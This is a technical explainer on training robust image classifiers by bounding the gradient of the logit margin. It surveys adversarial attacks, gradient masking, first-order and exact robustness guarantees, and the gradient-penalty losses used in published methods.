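# Bounding the gradient of the logit margin to train robust image classifiers

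## What does it take for a small change to an image to flip a classifier's prediction?

An image classifier, today usually a neural network, takes the pixel values of an image and assigns the image to one of a fixed list of classes. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can make such a network choose a wrong class. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example, and they call a classifier robust, for a given size of change, if no change of that size turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. One family of methods for training robust classifiers trains the network so that the correct class's lead in score over the other classes shrinks only slowly as the pixels change, which prevents a small change from erasing the lead. This reasoning is simple, but it is much harder to determine whether a network trained this way is robust or only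 resists the usual tools for finding adversarial examples.

### Logits, softmax and the logit margin

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. Write $a_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $y$ for the true class. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities:

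$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, which is near zero when the network assigns the true class a probability near one and grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero.

Take a photograph of a cat and a network with three classes.

| Class | Logit | Softmax probability | Lead of "cat" over this class |
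|---|---|---|---|
| cat (true) | 4.0 | 81.31% | |
| dog | 2.5 | 18.14% | 1.5 |
| truck | −1.0 | 0.55% | 5.0 |

The cross-entropy is $-\log 0.8131$, or about 0.21. The last column holds the logit margins, $a_y - a_j$ for each competing class $j$. When no competing class is named, "the margin" means the smallest of them, here 1.5. The prediction flips when some margin reaches zero. Suppose a change to the pixels moves the three logits to 3.1, 3.2 and −0.8. The cat's logit has fallen by 0.9 and the dog's has risen by 0.7. Either change alone would have left the margin between them positive, but together they reduce it from 1.5 to −0.1, so the network predicts "dog".

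A large margin does not prove robustness, because logits have no natural unit. Multiplying all three logits by ten raises the margin to 15 and lowers the cross-entropy to about 0.0000003, but does not change the predicted class of any image. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that such a rescaling can still make a network look far more robust under a standard test.

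### Perturbations and input gradients

A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of changes added to an image's pixel values $x$. Its size depends on the norm, the rule for measuring a list of numbers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general definition. Two norms matter for images. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or the straight-line distance. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it still lets an attacker change every pixel slightly. The symbol $\epsilon$ denotes the limit on a perturbation's size.

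*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public ranking of robust models, uses the customary l-infinity limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1, so a limit of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to eight steps. The l2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The two limits allow quite different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 size of about 1.74, well over the l2 limit.

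To find a harmful perturbation, an attacker usually starts from an input gradient. This is the list of rates at which some output of the network (the loss, a logit, a margin) changes as each pixel value changes, with the weights held fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies the gradients for training the weights, computes it at little cost. For the cross-entropy the input gradient has a form worth knowing. A rearrangement of the expression in Croce and Hein's paper gives

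$$\nabla_x(-\log p_y) = -\sum_{j \neq y} p_j \, \nabla_x (a_y - a_j)$$

so it is a sum of margin gradients, each weighted by the probability of the competing class. In the cat example the dog's margin has weight 0.18 and the truck's 0.0055: a step that raises the loss is almost entirely a step that closes the gap to "dog". With the logits ten times larger the dog's weight falls to about 0.0000003, and the loss gradient all but disappears.

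*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that changes as small as 8/255 can matter because an image has so many pixel values. If an output depends linearly on $n$ input values, with slopes that average $m$ in absolute value, then moving each value by $\epsilon$ in its worse direction shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. For example, if the cat-over-dog margin is 1.5 and its slopes average only 0.02 in absolute value, such a change of 8/255 across 3,072 values lowers the margin by 1.93, which is enough to flip the prediction. Dividing the margin by the sum of the absolute slopes gives the first-order radius, an estimate of the distance to a flip. It is only an estimate because a real network's slopes change from point to point.

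### The attacks

An attack is a procedure that searches for an adversarial example within the limit. White-box attacks use the network's weights and hence its gradients, while black-box attacks work without them.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the input gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Iterative attacks take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The basic iterative method (BIM) clips the result back into the allowed region after every step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does much the same, usually from a random starting point. The momentum iterative method (MIM) also carries over part of the earlier gradients, which steadies the direction.

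Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set up the search for a small adversarial change as an optimisation problem. Their attack, C&W, minimises the size of the perturbation plus a term that stays positive until a chosen wrong class has the largest logit. They tried seven versions of that term, and cross-entropy did worst. In later result tables, "CW" often means PGD run on their logit difference, the negative of the logit margin.

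Gradient-free attacks use only the network's outputs. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) turned SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) into an attack in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. SPSA nudges all pixels in random directions, records how the margin changes and estimates a slope from the differences. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help.

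The usual standard is now AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. One increases the cross-entropy, and the other decreases the logit margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. In the cat example that ratio is 1.5/5.0, or 0.3, and multiplying the logits by ten doesn't change it. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and the fourth is Square Attack. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail.

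### Adversarial training

The best-known defence trains the network on images perturbed by these attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, sought the weights that minimise the loss at the worst perturbation of each training image. Finding the exact worst case is infeasible, so each training step runs a short attack on the current network and then updates the weights on the perturbed images. For CIFAR-10 they ran seven PGD steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255, which makes training take several times as much computation. Their wide network's accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with adversarial training. A single FGSM step would take less computation, but at large $\epsilon$ the networks they trained that way had no resistance to PGD. The extra computation and lost accuracy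 explain the interest in penalties that might make networks as robust without running an attack during training.

### Why the reported accuracy depends on the attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. Researchers instead report accuracy under particular attacks, which is only an upper bound because an attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to the attack.

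For some networks, stronger attacks cause only a modest further drop in accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Results for other networks are very different. The table gives Croce and Hein's measurements for four CIFAR-10 models: Mądry and colleagues' model, the one from *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) by Mustafa and colleagues, and two 2020 defences, one by Pang and colleagues and one by Xiao and colleagues. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for the first three and 0.031, which is practically the same, for the last.

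| Accuracy (%) | Mądry | Mustafa | Pang | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.14 | 89.16 | 93.52 | 79.28 |
| PGD version, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 8.16 | 89.48 | 39.99 |
| PGD version, margin ratio | 44.28 | 1.13 | 0.00 | 32.34 |
| FAB | 44.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 33.91 | 35.82 | 20.44 |
| All four together | 44.04 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 18.50 |
| Originally reported | 47.04 | 32.32 | 31.4 | 52.4 |

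Testing Pang and colleagues' model with only the cross-entropy attack gives a robust accuracy of 89%, but the true figure is zero. FAB fooled Xiao and colleagues' model on no additional images, while random search reduced its robust accuracy to 20%. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of the 49 deterministic models in the study, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

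Stronger attacks had also broken earlier defences. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on another network's softened probabilities, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image. Uesato and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet defence from 75% to zero. A robust accuracy is therefore almost meaningless without the attack and the perturbation size, and one measured only with FGSM or a few steps of PGD is weak evidence of robustness.

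### Gradient masking

Many of these failures are caused by gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks miss nearby adversarial images because the gradients vanish or point in unhelpful directions. Some defences mask gradients by design, for example by adding a step that has no derivative, and some networks develop masking during training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masking. Their adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Masking is a direct concern for any method that trains input gradients to be small, because most attacks follow those gradients. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, calls such regularised models prime candidates for investigation.

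Athalye and colleagues listed five symptoms of an unreliable gradient. One is that one-step attacks beat iterative ones, which should never happen if the gradient is a reliable guide. Gomes measured a network trained on FGSM images at 16/255 that kept 77% accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, at 8/255 and 0% under PGD, an iterative one. Its accuracy without any attack was 71%, so the FGSM step made the images easier to classify.

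Another symptom is that gradient-free attacks succeed more often than gradient-based ones, even though the latter have strictly more information. Xiao and colleagues' model shows this symptom in the table above. When Croce and colleagues noticed it while preparing *RobustBench*, they reran Square Attack with thirty restarts, and the model's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Accuracy may also hardly fall as $\epsilon$ grows. In Gomes's tests, a published defence called Adversarial Interpolation kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 70% at 16/255, but only 39% under AutoAttack at 8/255. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a model that shows the expected drop, with accuracy under twenty-step PGD falling from 43.65% at 8/255 to 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and 0% at 64/255. The two remaining symptoms are that an attack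 with no limit on the perturbation fails to reach 100% success, and that random sampling near an image finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed.

Any of these five symptoms is good reason to distrust a result. Their absence is weaker evidence that the result is sound, and Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. Mustafa and colleagues argued from two of the checks that their defence did not mask gradients, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.28%. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that injects random noise into the network and shows none of the five symptoms, but fails when the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) identifies another failure that the checks do not detect, in which one term of the attack's loss dominates the gradient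 and steers the search in a poor direction. That loss is often the logit margin, whose two terms are the logits of the true class and its nearest competitor.

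## How does the demand for a stable prediction become a bound on a gradient?

A prediction is stable at an image $x$ if every logit margin stays positive under every perturbation within the limit. For an image that the network classifies correctly, write $m_j(x) = a_y(x) - a_j(x)$ for the margin over competing class $j$. The demand is then

$$m_j(x+\delta) > 0 \quad \text{for every } j \neq y \text{ and every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

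where $p$ names the norm that measures the perturbation, 2 or ∞ in the cases that matter here. Nobody can check this condition perturbation by perturbation. Near $x$, however, a smooth network behaves almost like a linear function of the pixels, and for a linear function the worst perturbation has a simple formula.

### The first-order condition

The linear approximation of the margin is

$$m_j(x+\delta) \approx m_j(x) + \langle \nabla m_j(x), \delta \rangle$$

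Here $\nabla m_j(x)$ is the margin gradient, and the angle brackets mean that each of its slopes multiplies the change to its own pixel value and the products add up. The margin shrinks most when this sum is as negative as possible. Hölder's inequality limits how negative it can get:

$$|\langle \nabla m_j(x), \delta \rangle| \le \|\nabla m_j(x)\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{with } \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

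The norm with index $q$ is the dual norm. For l2 perturbations it is the l2 norm, and for l-infinity perturbations it is the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes.

An attacker can reach the bound from Hölder's inequality. Under an l2 limit, the worst perturbation points against the margin gradient. Under an l-infinity limit, it moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$, against the sign of that value's slope. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the dual norm appears only because the perturbation may adapt to the gradient, so that its effects on the coordinates add up. The effects of random noise would mostly cancel. With 3,072 slopes of size 0.02, changing each value by 8/255 with a random sign typically shifts the margin by about 0.035, against 1.93 for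 the worst change.

In the linear approximation, then, the lowest margin an attacker can produce is $m_j(x) - \epsilon \|\nabla m_j(x)\|_q$. It stays positive exactly when

$$\|\nabla (a_y - a_j)(x)\|_q < \frac{a_y(x) - a_j(x)}{\epsilon}$$

This bound on the gradient must hold for every competing class, and each class has its own margin on the right-hand side.

Solving for $\epsilon$ instead gives the first-order radius for class $j$:

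$$r_j(x) = \frac{a_y(x) - a_j(x)}{\|\nabla (a_y - a_j)(x)\|_q}$$

In *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) derive the same ratio by finding the smallest perturbation that makes the two linearised logits tie. They also distinguish two quantities that are both called the margin. One is the difference between two outputs, which a single run of the network gives exactly. The other is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie. This distance is intractable to compute for a deep network, so they use the ratio as an estimate.

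### Log-probabilities give the same gradient

Some derivations start from softmax probabilities instead of logits. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, require $\log p_y - \log p_j$ to stay positive, expand both terms to first order and let the perturbation line up with the gradient. They then observe that the result is the margin gradient. The reason is visible in the logarithm of softmax:

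$$\log p_k = a_k - \log \sum_i e^{a_i}$$

The last term, the normaliser, is the same for every class, so it cancels in a difference:

$$\log p_y - \log p_j = a_y - a_j$$

The two sides are equal at every image, so their gradients are equal too. Replacing logits with log-probabilities does not change the bound.

The logarithm is essential to this. The probability gap $p_y - p_j$ reaches zero at the same images, but its gradient is different, so a radius computed from it can be badly wrong. With only two classes, dividing the probability gap by the norm of its gradient gives $\sinh(m)/\|\nabla m\|$ rather than $m/\|\nabla m\|$. For a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 4, the estimate is 0.91 instead of 0.5, which is the true distance if the logits are linear in the pixels.

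### The runner-up is not always the nearest threat

Suppose a three-class network gives the true class a logit of 5 and the other two classes logits of 3 and 1, and the gradients of the corresponding margins have l2 norms of 4 and 16.

| Competing class | Logit | Margin | Gradient norm (l2) | First-order radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| third | 1 | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |

The third class has the lowest logit and therefore the larger margin, but that margin closes four times as fast. By this estimate, a perturbation half as large is enough to reach the third class. At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 0.5, the gradient bound for this class is 4/0.5 = 8, and the actual norm is 16.

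*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds an attack on this formula, so the attack targets the class with the smallest ratio rather than the one with the highest competing logit. If the classifier's logits are linear, the images assigned to a given class fill a region with flat faces, one for each competing class that borders it, and the attack moves the image toward the nearest face.

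On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that adversarial images land mostly in the class that was second most probable for the original image. Part of this pattern may come from the attacks they used, FGSM and MIM, so it may not mean that a defence can ignore the other classes. Both attacks follow the gradient of the loss, which weights each margin gradient by the probability of the competing class. In the example, the second and third classes have softmax probabilities of 0.117 and 0.016, so their weighted gradient norms are 0.47 and 0.25. A step along the loss gradient would therefore go mainly towards the second class, even though the third is closer.

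Multiplying all the logits by ten raises the margins to 20 and 40 and the gradient norms to 40 and 160. The radii must stay at 0.5 and 0.25, because rescaling changes no prediction. But the radius computed from the probability gap rises from 0.91 to about six million in the two-class case.

### The same example under an l-infinity limit

An l2 gradient norm does not determine the l1 norm that an l-infinity limit calls for. With a margin of 2 and a limit of 8/255, the bound is

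$$\|\nabla m_j(x)\|_1 < \frac{2}{8/255} = 63.75$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this means the average absolute slope must be below 0.021. If the second class's gradient, which has an l2 norm of 4, is spread evenly over all the values, its l1 norm is 4 × √3072, or about 222, and the radius is 0.009, or 2.3/255. A gradient with the same l2 norm meets the bound only if it is concentrated on a small part of the image. If its slopes are equal in that part and zero elsewhere, the part can contain at most about 250 values.

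Changing the norm can also change which class is nearer. Suppose the third class's gradient has an l2 norm of 16 and is spread evenly over just 50 values. Its l1 norm is then 113, and the class's l-infinity radius is about 9/255. The second class is now nearer than the third, although it was farther under the l2 norm.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that image size also matters. For a given change per pixel value, a perturbation's l2 norm grows with the square root of the number of values $d$, while its l-infinity norm stays the same. If the limit on each norm is scaled to match, the first-order damage is proportional to $d$ times the average absolute slope under either norm. To keep the damage constant as images get larger, the average slope would have to fall as $1/d$. With the usual random starting weights it falls only as $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the damage grows as $\sqrt{d}$. Going from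 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies $d$ by 49 and the damage by seven. They prove this for the gradient of the loss before training, for almost all standard architectures. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training unless strong regularisation suppressed it.

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) derived the l-infinity form of the estimate in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*. To predict accuracy, they counted the test images whose radius exceeds the limit. The table compares that count with the accuracy they measured under attacks on the cross-entropy and on the logits.

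| Network and limit | Predicted accuracy | Cross-entropy attack | Logit attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |

MNIST is a set of small images of handwritten digits, and its customary perturbation limit is almost ten times that for CIFAR-10. The linear approximation is poor over such a distance, and here it underestimated the network's accuracy under attack by nearly forty percentage points. The close match on CIFAR-10 also calls for some caution, because the derivation assumes a one-step attack and the estimate may be too high for stronger ones. Twenty steps of PGD lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by about ten points more than FGSM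 did.

### The exact version

The first-order condition uses only the slopes at $x$, which can grow on the way to $x + \delta$. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, removed the approximation by replacing the gradient at $x$ with the largest gradient in a ball around it. Let $B_p(x,R)$ be the set of all inputs within distance $R$ of $x$. Their Theorem 2.1 states that the prediction does not change for any perturbation of size at most

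$$\alpha = \max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{ \min_{j \neq y} \frac{a_y(x) - a_j(x)}{\max_{z \in B_p(x,R)} \|\nabla (a_y - a_j)(z)\|_q},\ R \right\}$$

The proof follows the margin along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$. The fundamental theorem of calculus gives the change in the margin exactly, as the accumulated effect of the slopes met on the way:

$$m_j(x+\delta) = m_j(x) + \int_0^1 \langle \nabla m_j(x+t\delta), \delta \rangle \, dt$$

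If the perturbation lets class $j$ catch up with the true class, the left-hand side is zero or negative, so the integral must cancel the whole of $m_j(x)$. Applying Hölder's inequality at each point of the line gives

$$m_j(x) \le \|\delta\|_p \int_0^1 \|\nabla m_j(x+t\delta)\|_q \, dt$$

The integral is the average gradient norm along the line. If $\delta$ is no larger than $R$, the whole line lies inside the ball, and the average cannot exceed the maximum over the ball. Hence

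$$\|\delta\|_p \ge \frac{m_j(x)}{\max_{z \in B_p(x,R)} \|\nabla m_j(z)\|_q}$$

So a perturbation that flips the prediction to class $j$ either stays in the ball and is at least this large, or leaves the ball and is larger than $R$. The smaller of these two numbers is a lower bound in both cases, and its minimum over $j$ is a lower bound for every competing class. The argument works for any $R$, so we can choose the $R$ that gives the largest guarantee.

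The choice of radius involves a trade-off. Take the third class from the example, with its margin of 4, and suppose that the largest gradient norm within distance $R$ is $16 + 16R$. With a ball of radius 0.1, the ratio of the margin to this norm is 0.227, but the guarantee is only 0.1 because it cannot exceed the radius. A ball of radius 0.5 contains steeper points, so the ratio falls to 0.167. The guarantee is largest when the radius equals the ratio, at about 0.207. This is below the first-order estimate of 0.25 because it allows for steeper slopes nearby.

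The proof makes no assumption about how an attacker finds $\delta$, so the result is a guarantee against PGD, random search and attacks not yet invented. Gradient masking cannot inflate the guarantee, because a network that is flat at $x$ but steep a short distance away has a large maximum gradient over the ball. For images, one may also take the maximum only over the part of the ball where pixel values lie between 0 and 1, which can only increase the guarantee.

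The proof requires logits with continuous derivatives, which many networks lack, often because their layers use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a kink at zero. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, gave a simpler proof that avoids this problem. Let $L$ be the local Lipschitz constant of the margin, the largest rate at which it changes within the ball. Inside the ball, the margin's graph stays within a double cone with slopes $L$ and $-L$, so the margin cannot reach zero at any distance shorter than $m_j(x)/L$. For a smooth margin, $L$ is the largest dual norm of the gradient, which gives the original theorem. For a ReLU network, they replace this norm with the largest one-sided rate of change in any direction. Luo and colleagues describe another substitute for the gradient, the Clarke sub-differential, which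 assigns to each kink all the limits of nearby gradients and all weighted averages of those limits.

The maximum is still hard to compute. Hein and Andriushchenko derived upper limits on it for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, and for networks with one hidden layer. An upper limit is enough, since overestimating the gradient only makes the guarantee smaller. Weng and colleagues note that a closed formula is hard to derive for networks with more layers.

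### When the bound is exact

For a linear classifier, with logits $a_k(x) = \langle w_k, x \rangle$, the margin gradient is $w_y - w_j$ everywhere. Enlarging the ball costs nothing, and the guarantee becomes

$$\alpha = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{\langle w_y - w_j, x \rangle}{\|w_y - w_j\|_q}$$

Hein and Andriushchenko show that this bound is tight for linear classifiers, where a perturbation of exactly this size produces a tie. A general theorem of this kind therefore cannot guarantee a stable prediction under larger perturbations.

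For a deep network, there is a gap between the distance to the boundary that one can guarantee and the distance at which an attack succeeds. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built an attack that applies the linear formula repeatedly. It linearises the network, moves to the nearest linearised boundary, and repeats from there until the class changes. The size of any perturbation it finds is an upper limit on the distance to the true boundary, whereas the theorem gives a lower limit. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's l2 norm, compared with 12% for FGSM. The procedure is greedy, however, and may miss the smallest perturbation.

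### Why the bound applies to a difference of gradients

An older suggestion was to limit how fast each logit changes. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\nabla a_y - \nabla a_j\|_q \le \|\nabla a_y\|_q + \|\nabla a_j\|_q$$

so small individual gradients imply a small margin gradient. The converse is false. Take an image with two pixel values, and let the true logit have slopes 10 and 0 and the competing logit slopes 9 and 1. Their l2 norms are 10 and 9.06, but the difference has slopes 1 and −1 and a norm of only 1.41. With a margin of 2, the margin gradient gives a radius of 1.41, which is exact if the logits are linear. The sum of the two norms gives 0.105, less than a thirteenth of that.

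Two other common forms of the bound have the same weakness. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) gives the l2 radius for a pair of classes, then a lower limit on it that uses the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes of all logits. The limit holds because the norm of the difference between two rows of the Jacobian is at most √2 times the Frobenius norm. Luo and colleagues similarly bound the margin's Lipschitz constant by √2 times that of the whole list of logits. Both forms are valid and convenient, since one number serves for all pairs of classes. In the two-pixel example, both again give about 0.105.

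Bounds on each logit's separate gradient needlessly count slopes that all the logits share. Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes no margin, softmax probability or prediction, but it can make each separate gradient arbitrarily large. Limiting every separate gradient would therefore rule out some perfectly robust networks. Limiting the difference between gradients gives the same protection and constrains training less, which is why Hein and Andriushchenko's training penalty, cross-Lipschitz regularisation, uses differences of gradients.

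They found that replacing the maximum over a ball with a maximum over all possible inputs weakens the guarantee further. A good classifier should be nearly constant across large regions and change sharply between them, so a global maximum reflects the sharp transitions even for images far from them. In their networks with one hidden layer, guarantees from a global constant were on average 13% to 24% as large as the local ones on CIFAR-10 and 21% to 69% as large on MNIST, depending on the regularisation.

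### What has to be large is the ratio

Every version of the bound compares the gradient with the margin, because a small gradient alone does not protect a prediction. Dividing the logits 5, 3 and 1 by ten reduces the gradient norms from 4 and 16 to 0.4 and 1.6, but it also divides the margins by ten, so both radii stay the same. A training method that rewarded only small gradients could therefore succeed by shrinking all the logits towards zero.

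The cross-entropy works against this. Written in terms of margins it is

$$-\log p_y = \log\left(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(a_y - a_j)}\right)$$

which falls as the margins grow. In the example, dividing the logits by ten raises it from 0.14 to 0.91. Minimising the cross-entropy together with a gradient term therefore puts pressure on both parts of the ratio, although neither term contains the ratio itself.

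Shafahi and colleagues point out that a network can raise the ratio by widening the margin, by flattening the logits, or by making the gradients of the true and competing logits more alike, so that a perturbation that lowers one lowers the other too. On MNIST, they found that an adversarially trained network had smaller margins than an ordinary one, even though it had been trained on attacks designed to close them. Its margin gradients had shrunk far more, so the radii grew. They explain the smaller margins by suggesting that a network trained on adversarial images makes more mistakes, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so smaller margins give a lower loss.

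## How is the gradient bound written into the training objective?

The exact guarantee depends on the largest margin gradient anywhere in a ball around the image, which takes too much computation to find for a deep network at every training step. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore used the gradients at the training images as a proxy, as do the methods below. Most of these methods add a gradient penalty to the cross-entropy. The penalty grows with the norm of some input gradient and is multiplied by a fixed weight $\lambda$. The methods differ in which gradient they measure. Here $g_k$ is the input gradient of logit $a_k$, so the margin gradient for competing class $j$ is $g_y - g_j$.

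### The cross-Lipschitz penalty

For $n$ training images and $K$ classes, Hein and Andriushchenko's penalty is

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{nK^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{l,m=1}^{K} \|g_l(x_i) - g_m(x_i)\|_2^2$$

and training minimises the average cross-entropy plus $\lambda\Omega$. The inner sum runs over all pairs of classes, including pairs of wrong ones. With ten classes there are 45 different pairs, and nine of them involve the true class. With a thousand classes the figures are 499,500 and 999. Most of the terms therefore concern differences that do not appear in the bound.

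A little algebra shows what the sum measures. If $\bar g$ is the average of the $K$ gradients at an image, then

$$\frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{l,m} \|g_l - g_m\|_2^2 = \frac{2}{K} \sum_k \|g_k - \bar g\|_2^2$$

so the penalty is twice the variance of the logit gradients around their average. It pulls all of them towards a common gradient, and the true class has no special role. Like the cross-entropy, the penalty ignores any slope that all the logits share, which Hein and Andriushchenko give as the main difference from an earlier method that forced the network's global Lipschitz constant below one. For kernel classifiers the penalty is also convex in the trained parameters, so any minimum that training finds is a global one. Neural networks offer no such assurance.

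The penalty does not depend on the size of the margins. In the earlier three-class example, the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the margin gradients have norms 4 and 16. If the two margin gradients are at right angles, the squared gradient differences are 16 for the second class, 256 for the third and 272 for the pair of wrong classes. The third class, the nearest threat, accounts for 47% of the total and the second for 3%. But the penalty would be the same if the third logit were −50 with the same gradients, which would put that class at a first-order radius of 3.4 and make it harmless.

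### Penalising each logit's own gradient

Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, start from the fact that a ReLU network is a linear function of the image as long as the same units stay active. They define the "effective margin" as the smallest first-order l2 radius over the competing classes. They worry that training can keep lowering the cross-entropy by scaling up the logits instead of enlarging this radius.

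Their penalty does not contain the gradient differences that define the radius, however. For each image in a batch it adds up the squared norms of the separate logit gradients, which one can split into two parts:

$$\sum_k \|g_k\|_2^2 = \sum_k \|g_k - \bar g\|_2^2 + K\|\bar g\|_2^2$$

The first part is the cross-Lipschitz penalty for that image multiplied by $K/2$. The second part penalises the slope that all logits share, which does not affect any margin. In the earlier two-pixel example, where the logits had slopes (10, 0) and (9, 1), the shared slope accounts for 181 of the total of 182.

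This is less harmful than it looks. Most classifiers have a linear last layer, and subtracting the average of its rows from every row removes the shared slope without changing any margin. When Liu and Chan's objective is minimised, the shared slope must therefore already be zero at the training images, since otherwise the subtraction would lower the penalty and leave the margins the same. Their objective then agrees with the cross-Lipschitz one at the minimum, apart from a rescaled $\lambda$.

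The version that Liu and Chan use for large networks is harder to justify. To avoid computing one gradient per class, they penalise the gradient of a single weighted average of the logits:

$$\Big\|\nabla_x \sum_k w_k a_k(x)\Big\|_2^2 \quad \text{with } w_k = \frac{e^{a_k/t}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/t}}$$

The weights $w_k$ are treated as constants when the gradient is taken, and the temperature $t$ controls how even they are. At a very low temperature, only the largest logit counts. At a very high one, the weights are all $1/K$ and the penalty becomes $\|\bar g\|_2^2$, which measures only the shared slope. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Liu and Chan set $t$ to 40. At that temperature, logits of 5, 3 and 1 get nearly equal weights of 0.350, 0.333 and 0.317, so a network could remove most of the penalty by recentring its last layer, without changing any radius. They argue that the cross terms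 help by making the gradients of different classes less alike, but that argument concerns the directions of the gradients and does not show that the radius grows.

### Penalising only the runner-up

In *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2018) penalise a margin gradient directly, but only for the competing class with the highest logit. Their objective is

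$$-\log p_y + c\,\Big\|\nabla_x \Big(\max_{j \neq y} a_j - a_y\Big)\Big\|$$

where $c$ is a fixed weight. Any shared slope cancels, the true class appears in every term, and one gradient per image is enough. The drawback is the one that *DeepFool* avoids by comparing ratios. In the three-class example the penalty registers the second class's gradient of norm 4 and misses the third class's gradient of 16, although the third class is twice as close. Nothing pushes that steeper gradient down unless the third class's logit rises above the second's.

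### A hinge on the radius

All these penalties measure the gradient and leave the margin to the cross-entropy. Elsayed and colleagues put the ratio itself into the loss, using a hinge, a function that is zero once a quantity passes a target. With the terms added up over the competing classes, it is

$$\sum_{j \neq y} \max\left\{0,\ \gamma - \frac{a_y - a_j}{\|g_y - g_j\|_q}\right\}$$

The target $\gamma$ is a distance in the same units as the perturbation limit. With an l2 target of 0.5, the second class in the example contributes nothing because its radius is exactly 0.5. The third class contributes 0.25.

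When the network misclassifies an image, the margin is negative, so a steeper gradient lowers the loss. This makes geometric sense because a steeper slope brings the boundary closer to an image on the wrong side of it, but a gradient penalty would instead favor a smaller gradient there. The ratio also becomes unstable when the gradient is close to zero.

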